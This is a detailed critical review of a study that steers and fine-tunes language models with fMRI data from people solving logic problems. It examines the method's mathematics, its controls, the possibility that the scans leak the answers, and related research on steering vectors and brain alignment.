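A formula predicts a person's brain response to a problem from the model's representation of that problem. Researchers can then calculate which changes to the representation would bring the prediction closer to the person's actual response. Xiao and colleagues built two methods on this calculation. Neural activation guided representation intervention (NARI) changes the representation while the model is running, without changing the model's parameters. Neural activation guided representation fine-tuning (NARF) adjusts the parameters so that the model produces different representations.

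Both methods guide the model on problems it got wrong, using brain data only from people who got those problems right. The choice of scans therefore depends partly on the correct answers, although the formula itself contains no True or False labels.

### Fitting a formula to each brain

The formula is again the ridge regression ŷ = Wx + b, but x is now the attention output of a single layer. The researchers fitted a separate W and b for each person, layer and problem type. In a 32-layer model, that makes about 320 formulas for the middle half of the layers alone.

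Each formula was fitted to only 36 syllogistic or 34 transitive problems. The preprint describes held-out problems for the brain score but none for this step, so the problem the researchers want to correct was apparently also used to fit W. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), an audit of methods in this area, recommends choosing a direction on one set of data and testing it on another. The study does this when it tests newly generated problems, but not when it corrects the problems used in the scanner.

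The small number of problems also limits which changes the formula can produce. In ridge regression, each row of W is a weighted sum of the model's representations of the fitted problems, after subtracting their average. Any direction calculated from W is therefore a mixture of differences that already exist between those representations, and the brain data determine how to weight them. With 36 problems, there are at most 35 independent differences, in a space that often has several thousand dimensions.

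Xiao and colleagues argue that the method has some protection against noise. The direction depends on how similar the brain's responses to different problems are across all the chosen voxels, so noise in single voxels should partly average out.

### From the formula to a direction

The next step is to define a score S for how well the prediction matches the brain response. One option is the negative squared error:

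S = −½‖y − Wx‖²

This leaves out the intercept b, for reasons discussed below. The gradient of S is the direction in which a small change to x raises the score fastest:

∇ₓS = Wᵀ(y − Wx)

The term y − Wx is the prediction error for each voxel. Multiplying by Wᵀ, the transpose of W, converts these errors into changes to the representation. A number in x changes a lot if it has large weights for voxels with large errors.

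In an invented example, the representation is x = (1, 2) and the brain response in two voxels is y = (4, 1). W is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, so each number in x predicts one voxel.

- The prediction is Wx = (2, 2).
- The error is y − Wx = (2, −1).
- The gradient is Wᵀ(2, −1) = (4, −1).

The first number should rise and the second should fall. The first changes more because its voxel has the larger error and the larger weight.

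The gradient is about 4.12 long. If the largest change allowed is 2, shrinking the gradient to that length gives (1.94, −0.49). Adding this to x changes the prediction to about (5.88, 1.51). The prediction for the second voxel is now closer to its target of 1, but the prediction for the first has overshot its target of 4. Taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient after each therefore works better. In this example, small steps would lead to x = (2, 1), where the prediction matches the brain response exactly, after a total change of only 1.41.

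The researchers used cosine similarity by default instead of squared error because it worked slightly better. Cosine similarity compares the pattern across voxels and ignores its overall strength. In the example, its gradient is about (0.26, −0.13), so following it also raises the first number and lowers the second.

### How far the representation may move

Xiao and colleagues took up to 200 steps per problem with Adam, a standard optimisation method. Adam sets the step size for each number separately. If the gradient were (4, −1), its first step would move both numbers by the same amount, so its path differs somewhat from one that follows the plain gradient.

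They limited the total change Δx at each layer:

‖Δx‖ ≤ ασ

Here σ measures the spread of the model's representations at that layer, calculated as the root-mean-square distance between the representations of individual problems and their average. If σ were 1 in the example, a limit of 2 would correspond to α = 2. The researchers tested values of α up to 10, which allows a change ten times the typical distance from the average. They regard success at a small α as a sign of a more precise direction, since a large enough change to the representation can alter an answer in many ways.

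Scaling by σ makes α more comparable between models whose internal numbers differ in size. According to *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steering studies usually report strengths in raw units instead.

The changes go into the attention outputs in the middle half of the model's layers. After every five steps, the researchers ran the model with all of these layers changed and checked its answer. Correcting one answer with one person's scan could take up to 40 runs. The limit applies to each layer separately, but a change in one layer also affects what later layers receive, so the combined effect can be larger than the limit for one layer would allow.

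### Why leave out the intercept?

The fitted formula predicts the brain response as Wx + b, yet the researchers dropped b when they calculated the direction. In the example, suppose that b = (1, −1):

| | Prediction | Error | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without b | (2, 2) | (2, −1) | (4, −1) |
| With b | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |

This is an odd choice, because the prediction with b is better. It is already exactly right for the second voxel, so there is no reason to change the second number, but without b the method lowers that number anyway.

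The two gradients differ by (2, −1), which equals Wᵀb. To see what this term does, it helps to write out the intercept:

b = ȳ − Wx̄

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the model's representations and of the person's brain responses over all problems of one type. With b included, the method compares the brain response's deviation from its average with the representation's deviation from its average. Leaving b out adds the term Wᵀb, which is the same for every problem of that type, given the same person and layer, and so pushes every representation in the same direction. Xiao and colleagues call this a "systematic shift". With cosine similarity, the constant part doesn't separate as neatly from the problem-specific part, but the idea is the same.

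The researchers ran several ablations, tests that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes. Including b, which removes the shift, lowered the success rate at every limit on the size of the change. Even when random numbers replaced the brain data, the method worked better with a shift than without one, so some of the benefit doesn't depend on brain data. The researchers suggest that the shift corrects a bias in the model's representations. For example, if a model leans towards one answer, a constant push in the other direction could improve its results.

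To test the shift alone, they used random numbers with the same average as the real brain responses. These had a negligible effect, so they concluded that the method needs both the shift and the structure of the brain data. However, following the same procedure means fitting W to the random numbers too, so the control does not fully isolate the shift, because Wᵀb combines a real average response with a meaningless W. Applying Wᵀb by itself, with W fitted to the real scans, would test the shift more directly.

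The missing test matters because the shift b could make up much of the direction. If the formula fits a problem closely, Wx + b is already near y, so little of the direction is specific to that problem. With a perfect fit, the squared-error gradient without b would be exactly Wᵀb at the first step for every problem the model got wrong. How close the real fits come to this depends on the ridge penalty. A close fit could also partly explain why the version with b did worse.

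### Steering before brain data

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding something to its internal representations. The gradient version dates back to at least 2019, when Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, in *Plug and Play Language Models*, used a small classifier to recognise a topic or a positive tone and took gradient steps on GPT-2's hidden activations to make the text better match that topic or tone. They warned that unchecked steps soon produce unrealistic text that still satisfies the classifier, so they also kept the output close to what the unmodified model would write. In NARI, the formula fitted to brain activity replaces the classifier, and the limit on Δx is the main safeguard.

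Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used fixed directions instead. They looked for attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention step, whose outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones. They then shifted those heads' outputs in the "true" direction while the model wrote its answer. On questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, this raised the Alpaca model's truthfulness from 32.5% to 65.1%. Xiao and colleagues cite this work as a precedent for changing attention outputs.

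Li and colleagues also used α and σ, but their σ is the spread along one direction, while NARI's σ is the total spread over all directions. If a model's representations varied equally along 25 directions, the total spread would be five times the spread along any one of them. The same α can therefore mean a much larger change in NARI.

Brain data had also been used to steer language models before NARI. In *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States*, Andric (2025) used magnetic recordings from 12 people listening to stories to build a map of brain patterns for individual words. Andric then fitted a ridge regression from a model's hidden states to the main axes of that map and used the regression weights as steering directions. One direction changed how common the model's words were, while a random direction had no effect. That effect appeared in two small models but not in GPT-2.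 The brain data may have contributed less than the title suggests, because Andric also used word frequency to build the map. Andric used the same direction for every text, whereas NARI calculates a new one for each problem from people's responses to that problem.

### How reliable is steering?

A new problem has no brain scan, so NARI cannot calculate a direction for it. The researchers therefore averaged the successful changes for each problem type at each layer to get a "general direction". They then added a scaled version of it to the model's representations of new problems. This is ordinary steering with a fixed vector, which has had mixed results.

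*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested fixed vectors in two models on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. The effect varied widely between questions. In several sets, the vector pushed the model away from the desired answer on almost half of the questions. Some of the variation came from irrelevant details, such as whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, even though the researchers had balanced the labels when making the vectors.

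*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models. One of them, function vectors, averages the outputs of certain attention heads while a model follows worked examples, then adds the result when the model has no examples. With default settings, only 20% of the combinations of model and task reached 90% of the accuracy obtained with five worked examples. An extensive search for better settings raised that share to 52%.

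The general direction did not help two of the six models. Xiao and colleagues think those models made too few errors to yield a reliable direction. They also cite studies by Da Silva and colleagues and by Tan and colleagues as evidence that the success of steering depends on the model. Da Silva and colleagues' study supports that claim, but Tan and colleagues found that success depended mostly on the set of questions, with similar results in both of their models. Their study is therefore better evidence that steering is unreliable in general than that its success depends on the model.

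Later work helps explain when fixed vectors succeed. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering works better when the individual differences being averaged point in similar directions. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) compared the distance between a model's average representations of desired and undesired answers with the spread around each average. Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio correlated at 0.76 with how well steering worked, though they did not test whether better separation causes better steering. These results support the worry about models with few errors, because an average of a few changes can easily reflect quirks of those particular problems.

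A fixed vector may also strengthen whichever answer a model already favours. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) made a vector from the difference between a model's representations of correct and wrong answers. On questions about safety and social bias, adding it pushed the model further towards the answer it already favoured, whether correct or wrong. The general direction comes from changes that turned wrong answers into right ones, so it may behave differently. But because it is fixed, it cannot adjust to whether the model is about to get a new problem right or wrong.

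Successful steering doesn't show that a model has reached the state it would reach by solving the problem unaided. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, examined two vectors that worked, one for putting verbs into the past tense and one for translating English into Spanish. The vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the model's representations with misleading examples and with correct ones. They had little effect when scaled down to the size of that difference. NARI's limits are measured differently, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but an answer corrected only at a high α could likewise come from a state that the model would never reach on its own.

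## Did the brain-derived change correct wrong answers?

Xiao and colleagues tested NARI on six of the ten models: Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, Llama2-7B-Chat, Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Phi-4-mini-Instruct. For each model, they used the scanner problems that the model had answered wrongly and at least one of the ten people had answered correctly. NARI corrected all of these errors when the researchers allowed large enough changes. Two controls without brain data corrected fewer, and they did especially badly when the changes had to be small.

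The models made few errors. Llama2-7B-Chat, the weakest, got 20 of the 70 problems wrong, so the six models made at most 120 errors in total.

### What the 100% means

Every answer is either True or False, so a model corrects a wrong answer by switching to the other one, even if it handles the premises no better. Any change that pushes the model from True to False will correct a wrong "True".

The procedure also had many chances to produce that switch. The researchers checked the answer after every five steps and stopped as soon as it was correct, even if further steps would have switched it back. They counted the problem as corrected if this worked with any one person's scan. A problem that all ten people had solved could go through up to 400 checks, 40 for each scan.

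Individual scans did less well. For each person, the researchers calculated the share of problems that the person's scan could correct, among those that a model had got wrong and the person had got right. This share ranged from 52% to 86%, and was below 60% for three of the ten people.

Combining the scans accounts for much of the rise to 100%. Suppose that eight people solved a problem, and that each of their scans had a 52% chance of correcting the model, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would succeed is:

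1 − 0.48⁸ ≈ 0.997

Even if each scan had only a 30% chance of correcting an error, the combined chance would be about 94%. Real scans are not independent, because some errors are harder to correct than others, so combining them helps less than this suggests. The news portal NetEase (网易) describes the result as full coverage of the errors in the analysis, which is more accurate than calling it a success rate.

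The researchers also tried changing the layer outputs instead of the attention outputs, and again corrected every error. The combined figure is probably too lenient a measure to show which version is better.

In this form, NARI is not a practical way to get better answers, because it requires a brain scan of someone solving the same problem and uses the correct answer to determine when to stop. The experiment is useful as a test of whether brain data point in a better direction than random data do, but the 100% result cannot show that without the controls.

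### Did random data work as well?

Xiao and colleagues compared NARI with two controls that used no brain data. One used random signals, and they argue that it isolates what the model's own representations contribute. They therefore attribute NARI's lead over this control to the brain data.

In the first control, the researchers replaced the voxel responses with random numbers and followed the same procedure, from the ridge regression to the check after every five steps. In the second control, they drew as many random directions as NARI had used and tried each one at several strengths. They counted a problem as corrected if any direction worked at any strength. They ran both controls three times with different random numbers. They plotted the controls' success rates but did not state them in the text, where they described NARI's success rate as "much higher" when only small changes were allowed.

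Random directions are a weak control. If a representation has 4,096 numbers, a random change typically has only 1/√4096, or 1/64, of its length along any given direction. If the answer depends on one particular direction, nearly all of a random change has no effect on it. This control also had fewer attempts at the smallest limits. The researchers tried strengths from σ to ασ, which are equal when α = 1, so each random direction then had one attempt, while NARI could have up to 40 per scan.

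Random signals are a stronger control because a direction calculated from them is still a mixture of differences between the model's own representations of the problems, and some of those differences matter for the answer. This control also had as many checks as NARI, so the generous stopping rule raises both success rates but does not explain the gap between them. NARI's lead over this control is therefore the best evidence in this experiment that the scans contributed something.

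The results for small changes are the most informative in this comparison. When large changes are allowed, many directions can switch the answer, so a high success rate is weaker evidence that a particular direction is good.

### What happened to answers that were already right?

The researchers also applied a similar procedure to problems that the models had answered correctly, this time with at most 50 steps. Averaged across people, the share of right answers that became wrong rose with the size of the change allowed:

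| Limit α | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 13.0% |
| 3 | 23.6% |
| 5 | 32.0% |
| 10 | 37.6% |

These losses would matter to anyone who used the method without knowing the answers. Llama2-7B-Chat got 50 problems right and 20 wrong. Suppose that one person's scan corrected 70% of the wrong answers and made 37.6% of the right ones wrong. The model would gain 14 correct answers and lose about 19. At the same rates, a model with only five errors would lose about 24 correct answers and could gain at most five. At α = 1, either model would lose about one correct answer, but a single scan might also correct far fewer errors.

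Xiao and colleagues argue that correct answers becoming wrong doesn't count against the method. They imagine a boundary between right and wrong answers that people and models share. If the person is right and the model is wrong, their representations are on opposite sides, so moving the model's towards the person's should correct the answer. If both are right, the person's representation could be nearer to the boundary than the model's, and moving the model's towards it could weaken a correct answer. They conclude that only the model's errors provide a clear test.

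This explains why a correct answer might become less secure, but not why it would become wrong. If two points are on the same side of a straight boundary, every point between them is on that side too. The answer can become wrong only if the boundary is curved, the change goes past the person's representation, or the change misses it. The last two are quite possible, because the researchers fitted the formula to a few dozen noisy responses, and α = 10 allows very large changes. If the researchers included scans from people who had answered wrongly, those scans might explain why some correct answers became wrong. But people got only 13.6% of the problems wrong on average, so those scans are unlikely to account for most of the 37.6%.

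### Which brain regions and people worked best?

In all six models, voxels from the reasoning regions corrected more errors than voxels from the multiple-demand or language networks. This fits the brain scores, which were also highest in the reasoning regions for syllogistic problems. However, the researchers kept the top 10% of voxels within each outline, so larger outlines supplied more voxels. They don't describe a comparison using equal numbers of voxels.

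The reasoning regions are not essential for correcting errors either. In a later experiment on a second dataset, the researchers used only voxels from the multiple-demand network and still corrected about 80% of the errors.

Changes derived from the scans of people who solved more problems tended to correct more of the models' errors. Across the ten people, the correlation was 0.61 (p = 0.059), just missing the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.9.

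Most of this correlation came from two models. It was 0.68 for Llama2-7B-Chat and 0.50 for Llama3-8B-Instruct, but only 0.09 for the other four combined, so Xiao and colleagues describe it as a possible link that depends on the choice of model. If the link is real, people who reason well may produce brain patterns that are more useful to a model. They may also just have paid more attention and kept stiller in the scanner, which would make their data cleaner.

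### Can one direction help with new problems?

The researchers also tested whether the scans can help with problems that nobody has solved in a scanner. They used the general direction, which is the average of the successful changes. Applying it to a new problem requires no scan or correct answer, and takes almost no extra computation.

On newly generated problems, the general direction raised the accuracy of four of the six models. Accuracy typically rose at moderate strengths and fell again at higher ones. Random directions made little or no difference at any strength.

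The researchers tried ten multiples of the average change to find the best strength for each model. The multiples ran from 0.1 to 1.0 for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, Llama2-7B-Chat and Phi-4-mini-Instruct, and from 0.02 to 0.2 for Llama3-8B-Instruct. The preprint gives no ranges for Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, so these are probably the two models that did not benefit.

The researchers don't say in the preprint whether they chose the strengths on separate problems. If they chose them from the test results, the reported gains are somewhat too high. They ran the same search for random directions, but choosing the best of ten strengths helps little when all ten give nearly the same accuracy. The search also makes the method harder for others to use, because they would need problems with known answers to find a suitable strength for another model. The strengths that suit Phi-4-mini-Instruct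 may be far too high for Llama3-8B-Instruct.

The researchers also varied the number of people whose scans contributed to the general direction. The results improved gradually as they added people. Starting with the most accurate people worked slightly better, and adding the less accurate ones didn't make the results worse. The benefit therefore doesn't seem to depend on one or two unusual brains.

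It is harder to tell how much of the benefit comes from brain data. The researchers averaged only changes that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, so the correct answers helped select the general direction. The successful changes from random signals had passed the same selection, and their average might also improve accuracy. The researchers compared the general direction only with random directions that had not been selected this way.

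Steering can also improve logical reasoning without brain data. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) addresses models' tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. For example, "All roses need water; all flowers need water; so all roses are flowers" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from the premises. The paper tested fixed vectors and vectors that depend on the input, and found that steering reduced this tendency and made models more accurate on syllogisms. These gains can't be compared directly with those in the brain study, which used invented words to keep believability out of its problems. A fairer comparison would use the same 70 problems to calculate a vector from the models' representations of right and wrong answers, and test it on the same new problems.

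A gain from the general direction doesn't show that the brain data identified a uniquely good way to change the model, because other directions might produce a similar gain. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), compared vectors made from seven types of prompt. For the same target behaviour, the vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well.

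Xiao and colleagues attribute the two failures to having too few errors to average, and suggest that more advanced steering methods might help. Another possible cause comes from Braun's thesis, which found that steering is unreliable when a single straight direction poorly approximates how a model represents the behaviour. If a model's errors need very different changes, averaging more of them would not produce a better vector. To test the explanation given by Xiao and colleagues, researchers could recalculate the direction for Llama2-7B-Chat from only a few of its 20 errors and see whether the benefit disappears.

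### A model that writes out its reasoning

The researchers also adapted NARI to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before it answers. Because it works through the problem over many tokens, they no longer used the representation at a single token. Instead, they averaged the representations at each layer over all n tokens of the written reasoning:

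r̄ = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

They fitted a formula that predicted the brain responses from this average, and used it to calculate a change as before. They then added the same change at every token while the model wrote its reasoning again. They ran at most 50 steps for each scan and checked after every five, so the model had up to ten new attempts per scan.

Some of these attempts led to the right answer. The researchers took the smallest successful change for each problem, averaged these changes into a general direction, and tested that direction on new problems. They see the experiment as a promising start for work on slower, more complex thinking, although the scans come from people who mostly answered within three seconds.

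Corrections are harder to interpret in this model. The researchers had it always choose the most probable next token, so without any change it would write the same reasoning every time. Even a meaningless change can alter an early word, and all the text after it may then differ. A small model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on another, so the new reasoning could reach the right answer by luck. The researchers therefore needed the random controls here too, and they repeated them for this model. The method also cannot target the step where the reasoning went wrong, because it makes the same change at every token.

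## What in the brain signal does the work, and do models reason as people do?

NARI corrected more errors with real scans than with random numbers, especially when the changes had to be small, so the scans probably contributed something. Xiao and colleagues go further and conclude that language models and the human brain "share partially overlapping mechanisms for deductive reasoning". A simpler explanation is that the scans contain a trace of each person's answer, and that this trace switched the models' answers. Xiao and colleagues report no test that would rule this out for NARI.

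### From a corrected answer to a shared mechanism

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If a model and a brain represent problems in a shared space, then moving the model's state towards that of a person who solved the problem should correct the model's error.
2. Moving it that way does correct the error.
3. So the model and the brain share at least part of a space.
4. So they share part of the mechanism for deduction.

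The existence of a shared space doesn't follow deductively from the corrections. "If A, then B; B; so A" is an invalid form of argument, because B may have another cause. Xiao and colleagues word this step cautiously, saying that a correction can "inversely suggest" a shared space. That is a reasonable way to argue in science, but its strength depends on how often corrections would happen without a shared space:

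new odds = old odds × P(correction | shared space) / P(correction | no shared space)

Suppose a shared space made a correction certain. If corrections would happen 90% of the time without a shared space, seeing a correction multiplies the odds of a shared space by only 1.1. If they would happen 20% of the time, it multiplies the odds by 5. The random-signal control helps estimate how often corrections would happen without a shared space, but only by assuming that the scans contain nothing useful. It can't show how often they would happen if the scans contained something useful other than reasoning.

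Xiao and colleagues imagine a boundary between right and wrong answers, which assumes that people and models are points in one space. The experiment did not measure where a person's state lies in the model's space, and only the fitted formula connects a scan to the model. Within one type of problem, the predictions of such formulas reach only about 27% of the noise ceiling, so they locate the person's state very loosely.

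Xiao and colleagues argue that problems the model gets right and a person gets wrong are uninformative, because if a change derived from that person's scan made the model wrong too, it might simply have damaged the model's ability to process language. But researchers could allow for this by also applying changes of the same size derived from the scans of people who answered the same problem correctly. If the changes only caused damage, both kinds should make the model wrong about equally often. If changes from the scans of people who were wrong did so more often, that would show that the scans contain something about each person's judgement, though it could be the reasoning or just the answer. People made few errors, so the comparison would rest on few problems.

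Even a shared space would not show that models and people reason by the same mechanism. A person and a calculator can get the same answer by different methods. The study compares one state of the model, just before it answers, with one brain pattern per problem. Both may reflect the result of the reasoning as well as the premises. Neither measurement records the steps from premises to result, so the study's conclusion about mechanisms goes beyond its data.

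### Could the scans contain the answer?

The scans might contain the answer, but this is inferred from the experiment's design and is not a published finding. People answered by pressing one of two buttons, and the reasoning regions include parts of two brain areas involved in movement, the precentral gyrus and the basal ganglia, so the scans could have picked up which button was pressed. The chosen voxels may have missed the area that controls the fingers, because they came from small spheres rather than whole areas. Even then, the scans would contain the answer if a region responded differently to "this follows" and "this doesn't follow".

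NARI used a scan only when the person was right and the model was wrong. The person's answer was therefore always the opposite of the model's, and any trace of that answer in the scan would indicate the correct answer.

To see how this could work, imagine a single voxel whose response y is +1 when the person answers True and −1 when the person answers False. The model gets most problems right, so its own states probably differ between True and False problems. Ridge regression can use that difference to predict the voxel, giving a list of weights w that points roughly from the model's False states to its True states. Leaving averages aside, the squared-error score from NARI gives this direction:

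∇S = (y − w·x)w

If the model wrongly leans towards False, w·x might be −0.6. The person answered True, so y = 1 and the direction is 1.6w, which pushes the model towards True. If the model wrongly leans towards True, the signs reverse and the direction pushes it towards False. Either push can correct the answer without any information about how the premises relate to each other.

This would explain why random numbers, which contain no information about the answer, did worse. It would also explain why small changes were often enough, since moving along a direction that separates True from False is an efficient way to switch between them.

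The way the researchers processed the scans might strengthen such a trace. GLMSingle, the program that estimated the brain responses, tuned its settings on groups of problems with the same correct answer, so it favoured settings that made the responses within each group look alike. The effect is probably minor, because the grouping affects only the tuning.

The wording of a conclusion could also hint at the answer. Half of the conclusions with "not" are false, compared with a quarter of the others, so a brain region that responded only to negation would provide a weak clue.

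The best evidence against this explanation comes from NARF, the method that changes a model's parameters. When Xiao and colleagues trained models with a numerical code for the correct answer in place of the scans, the code helped no more than random numbers did, while real scans helped more. The benefit in training is therefore unlikely to come from the answer alone. But those models were already learning from the correct answers, so a second copy may have added little. NARI's formula contains no answer labels, so a trace of the answer in the scans could matter much more there.

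The general direction provides a less decisive check. If each successful change only pushed a model towards the other answer, changes from True to False and from False to True would partly cancel when averaged. What remained would push the model towards the same answer on every new problem. On a balanced test, that could help only by offsetting a model's bias towards one answer. Four of the six models improved on new problems, so either they had such a bias or the direction did more than push them towards one answer. Counting how often each model answered True before and after the change would help to distinguish these possibilities.

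Xiao and colleagues repeated their experiments with scans of 20 people from the Human Connectome Project, a large collection of brain scans. During the scans, people saw two pairs of images, worked out whether the top pair differed in shape or texture, and judged whether the bottom pair differed in the same way. The researchers gave five language models written descriptions of the images. NARI again corrected more errors than either control, which makes it less likely that the original result was peculiar to the first set of scans.

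But these participants also answered by pressing a button. The researchers grouped correct trials by whether the answer was yes or no when they estimated the brain responses, so the tuning followed the answer even more closely than before. A trace of the answer could therefore explain this result too.

A direct test would be to train a classifier to tell True from False problems using the chosen voxels, then try it on problems left out of the training. The preprint reports no such test. The score would have to weight True and False equally, because most of the correct answers are True. If the classifier succeeded, researchers could repeat NARI without the precentral gyrus, and again with coded answers instead of scans. If the coded answers corrected as many errors with equally small changes, the corrections would not be evidence of shared reasoning. The scans and code are public, so none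 of this requires new recordings.

Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Reason to Play*, controlled for movement more carefully when they compared reasoning models with people learning video games in a scanner. They predicted brain activity from several groups of variables at once: the model's internal state, the buttons pressed, the game and level, and the time. This let them separate the model's contribution from activity that button presses could explain. The same method would help in the logic study, but if one button always meant True, it would also remove any brain activity related to the judgement itself. Separating the judgement from the movement would require a new experiment in which the buttons swap meanings partway through.

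### Did training make the models more like the brain?

If training on the brain data made the models reason more like people, one might expect their brain scores to rise. Xiao and colleagues tested this with two measures of similarity, which gave different results.

The training was designed to increase the first measure, which is how closely Wx, the predicted brain response without the intercept, matches the pattern across a person's voxels. This measure rose considerably in models trained with brain data and hardly at all in models trained only on the correct answers. The second measure, based on the standard brain score, compares each voxel's predicted and measured responses across problems. Training with brain data did not consistently raise or lower it.

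Xiao and colleagues reply that a useful signal need not increase overall similarity. People make mistakes too, so a more accurate model won't necessarily be more like them. The brain data also guided the models mainly on problems they had got wrong, while the standard score covers all the problems. This is a fair point, especially for the strongest models. Llama3.3-70B-Instruct made only two errors, so it received no brain guidance on 68 of the 70 problems.

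The difference may also arise because a constant shift in the predictions can raise the measure used in training and leave the standard score unchanged. Suppose the formula predicts values of 1, 2 and 3 for one voxel on three problems. If training moves the model's states so that the predictions become 5, 6 and 7, they may be much closer to the measured values, but their correlation with those values is the same. Dropping the intercept adds such a shift to the direction, so the increase in the training measure doesn't show that the models came to distinguish between problems more as people do.

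The researchers' reply is therefore a better defense of the method than of the claim about shared mechanisms. Brain data could be useful for training without making a model more human-like overall, but if so, better accuracy is not evidence that the model has become more human-like.

Other studies also find that a model's ability and its similarity to the brain don't always increase together. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) compared eight language models with the brain's language network at 34 points in their training. The match rose sharply until the models had seen about 8 billion tokens, then levelled off, although training continued to about 300 billion. The match followed scores on grammar tests more closely than scores on tests of world knowledge and reasoning, which kept improving after it levelled off.

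This fits the evidence that language and reasoning depend on largely separate brain areas. It doesn't show that models come to resemble the reasoning areas instead, because the main comparison covered only the language network. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest looking at other networks, as the logic study does, but Xiao and colleagues tested only untrained and fully trained models. Testing versions saved throughout training would show whether the match with the reasoning regions improves as a model learns to solve the problems. An improvement would be stronger evidence that similarity and reasoning are linked, but it wouldn't prove a shared mechanism.

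Similarly, in the video game study, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B best predicted brain activity, while the much larger DeepSeek V4-Pro played most like people.

### Understanding a problem and working it out

A model could represent a problem much as a person does and still solve it differently. Three recent studies are relevant, although none scanned people solving logic puzzles.

He, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Far from the Shallow*, tried to isolate the part of a model's state that relates to reasoning. They used simple tests to find where different abilities level off in Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers. Grammar levelled off at layer 6, meaning at layer 20 and reasoning at layer 30. The reasoning test asked which properties invented things inherit from the class they belong to, so it somewhat resembled the problems about blons. The researchers then predicted the layer-30 state from the layer-20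 state and kept what was left over:

E = H₃₀ − g(H₂₀)

H is the model's state at a layer, and g is a formula fitted by ridge regression. The researchers treated the remainder, E, as the reasoning part, and isolated the grammar and meaning parts in the same way.

They compared these parts with recordings from electrodes in nine neurosurgical patients listening to a 30-minute podcast. The reasoning part predicted some brain activity that the other parts did not. Its match with the brain peaked about 350 to 400 milliseconds after the start of a word, later than for the other parts. The model's full state predicted brain activity mostly through simpler features such as vocabulary and grammar.

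This gives some support to the idea that models and brains share more than the basics of language. But E contains everything in layer 30 that a linear formula can't predict from layer 20, which may include general knowledge as well as reasoning. The patients were also following a story rather than making logical deductions. *Far from the Shallow* is more useful to the logic study for its method than for this finding. Removing simpler features first would show how much of the 27% score depends on them.

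Botos and colleagues had data from people solving problems, though of a different kind. Thirty-two people learned games with coloured squares by working out the rules as they played, and eight reasoning models played the same games from text descriptions. Most of the models needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time. People then typically took 32 steps to win the same level again, while the models' medians ranged from 45 to 88. Some models repeated their first winning route exactly, even when their written reasoning had mentioned a shorter one. This happened less often in the larger Qwen models and almost never in the DeepSeek models, so it is not a fixed difference between people and machines.

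The models' internal states predicted brain activity about ten times as well as the internal states of agents trained specifically on the games. But the researchers recorded the models' states before the models wrote any reasoning or chose a move. The match hardly changed when the researchers gave the models hints about the rules or cut the history of play to a tenth of its length. Botos and colleagues conclude that the match reflects how the models represent the current state of the game rather than how they learn or plan. Their method was not designed to detect similarities in planning, so these may still exist.

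Xiao and colleagues also recorded the models' states before any output, but their models had to give the answer in the first word. Those states are therefore more likely to contain both the results of reasoning and the answer itself. Because they may contain the answer, the missing test for True and False matters a great deal.

Researchers could test whether a model's reasoning resembles a person's by comparing brain activity with what the model writes as it works. Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Brain Alignment of Reasoning and Action Representations from Vision-Language and Action Models*, using the same game recordings and a version of Qwen3.5 that writes out its reasoning. The model's state at the end of its reasoning predicted brain activity less well (a correlation of 0.012) than its state at the end of its final answer (0.031). Activity related to movement could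 account for part of the difference, because the answer was a recommended move and the people in the scanner were pressing keys to make moves.

The difference also depends on how the researchers summarised the reasoning. When they averaged the model's states over the whole text instead of using only the last one, the correlation rose to 0.036, about the same as for the end of the answer. Oota and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and tested only one model in this way, so it is only weak evidence that written reasoning is less brain-like than the final answer. It gives some support to the averaging that Xiao and colleagues used for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

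## How have other attempts to train AI on brain data turned out?

Several groups trained AI models on brain recordings before Xiao and colleagues did, with mixed results. Speech models improved most clearly. Text models usually gained little on standard language tests, and an attempt to improve moral judgement brought no consistent benefit. Most of these groups trained models to predict brain activity recorded while people read or listened to stories. Xiao and colleagues instead corrected a model's mistakes using scans of people solving problems.

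### The first attempts

The idea goes back at least to 2014, when Fyshe and colleagues built numerical representations of single words that had to fit brain recordings as well as text. In *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models*, Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe (2019) applied it to a whole language model. They used BERT, an early transformer that learns to fill in missing words, and recordings of people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter novel. The fMRI data came from nine people and the magnetic recordings (MEG) from eight.

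The researchers added a layer that turned BERT's representation of the latest 20 words into a prediction of the fMRI response. They trained BERT and the new layer together to reduce the prediction error. This training changes BERT itself, whereas calculating a brain score changes only the prediction formula. The tuned models predicted brain activity in unseen parts of the chapter better than the original did, especially in language areas. Tuning on one person's scans also improved predictions for other people.

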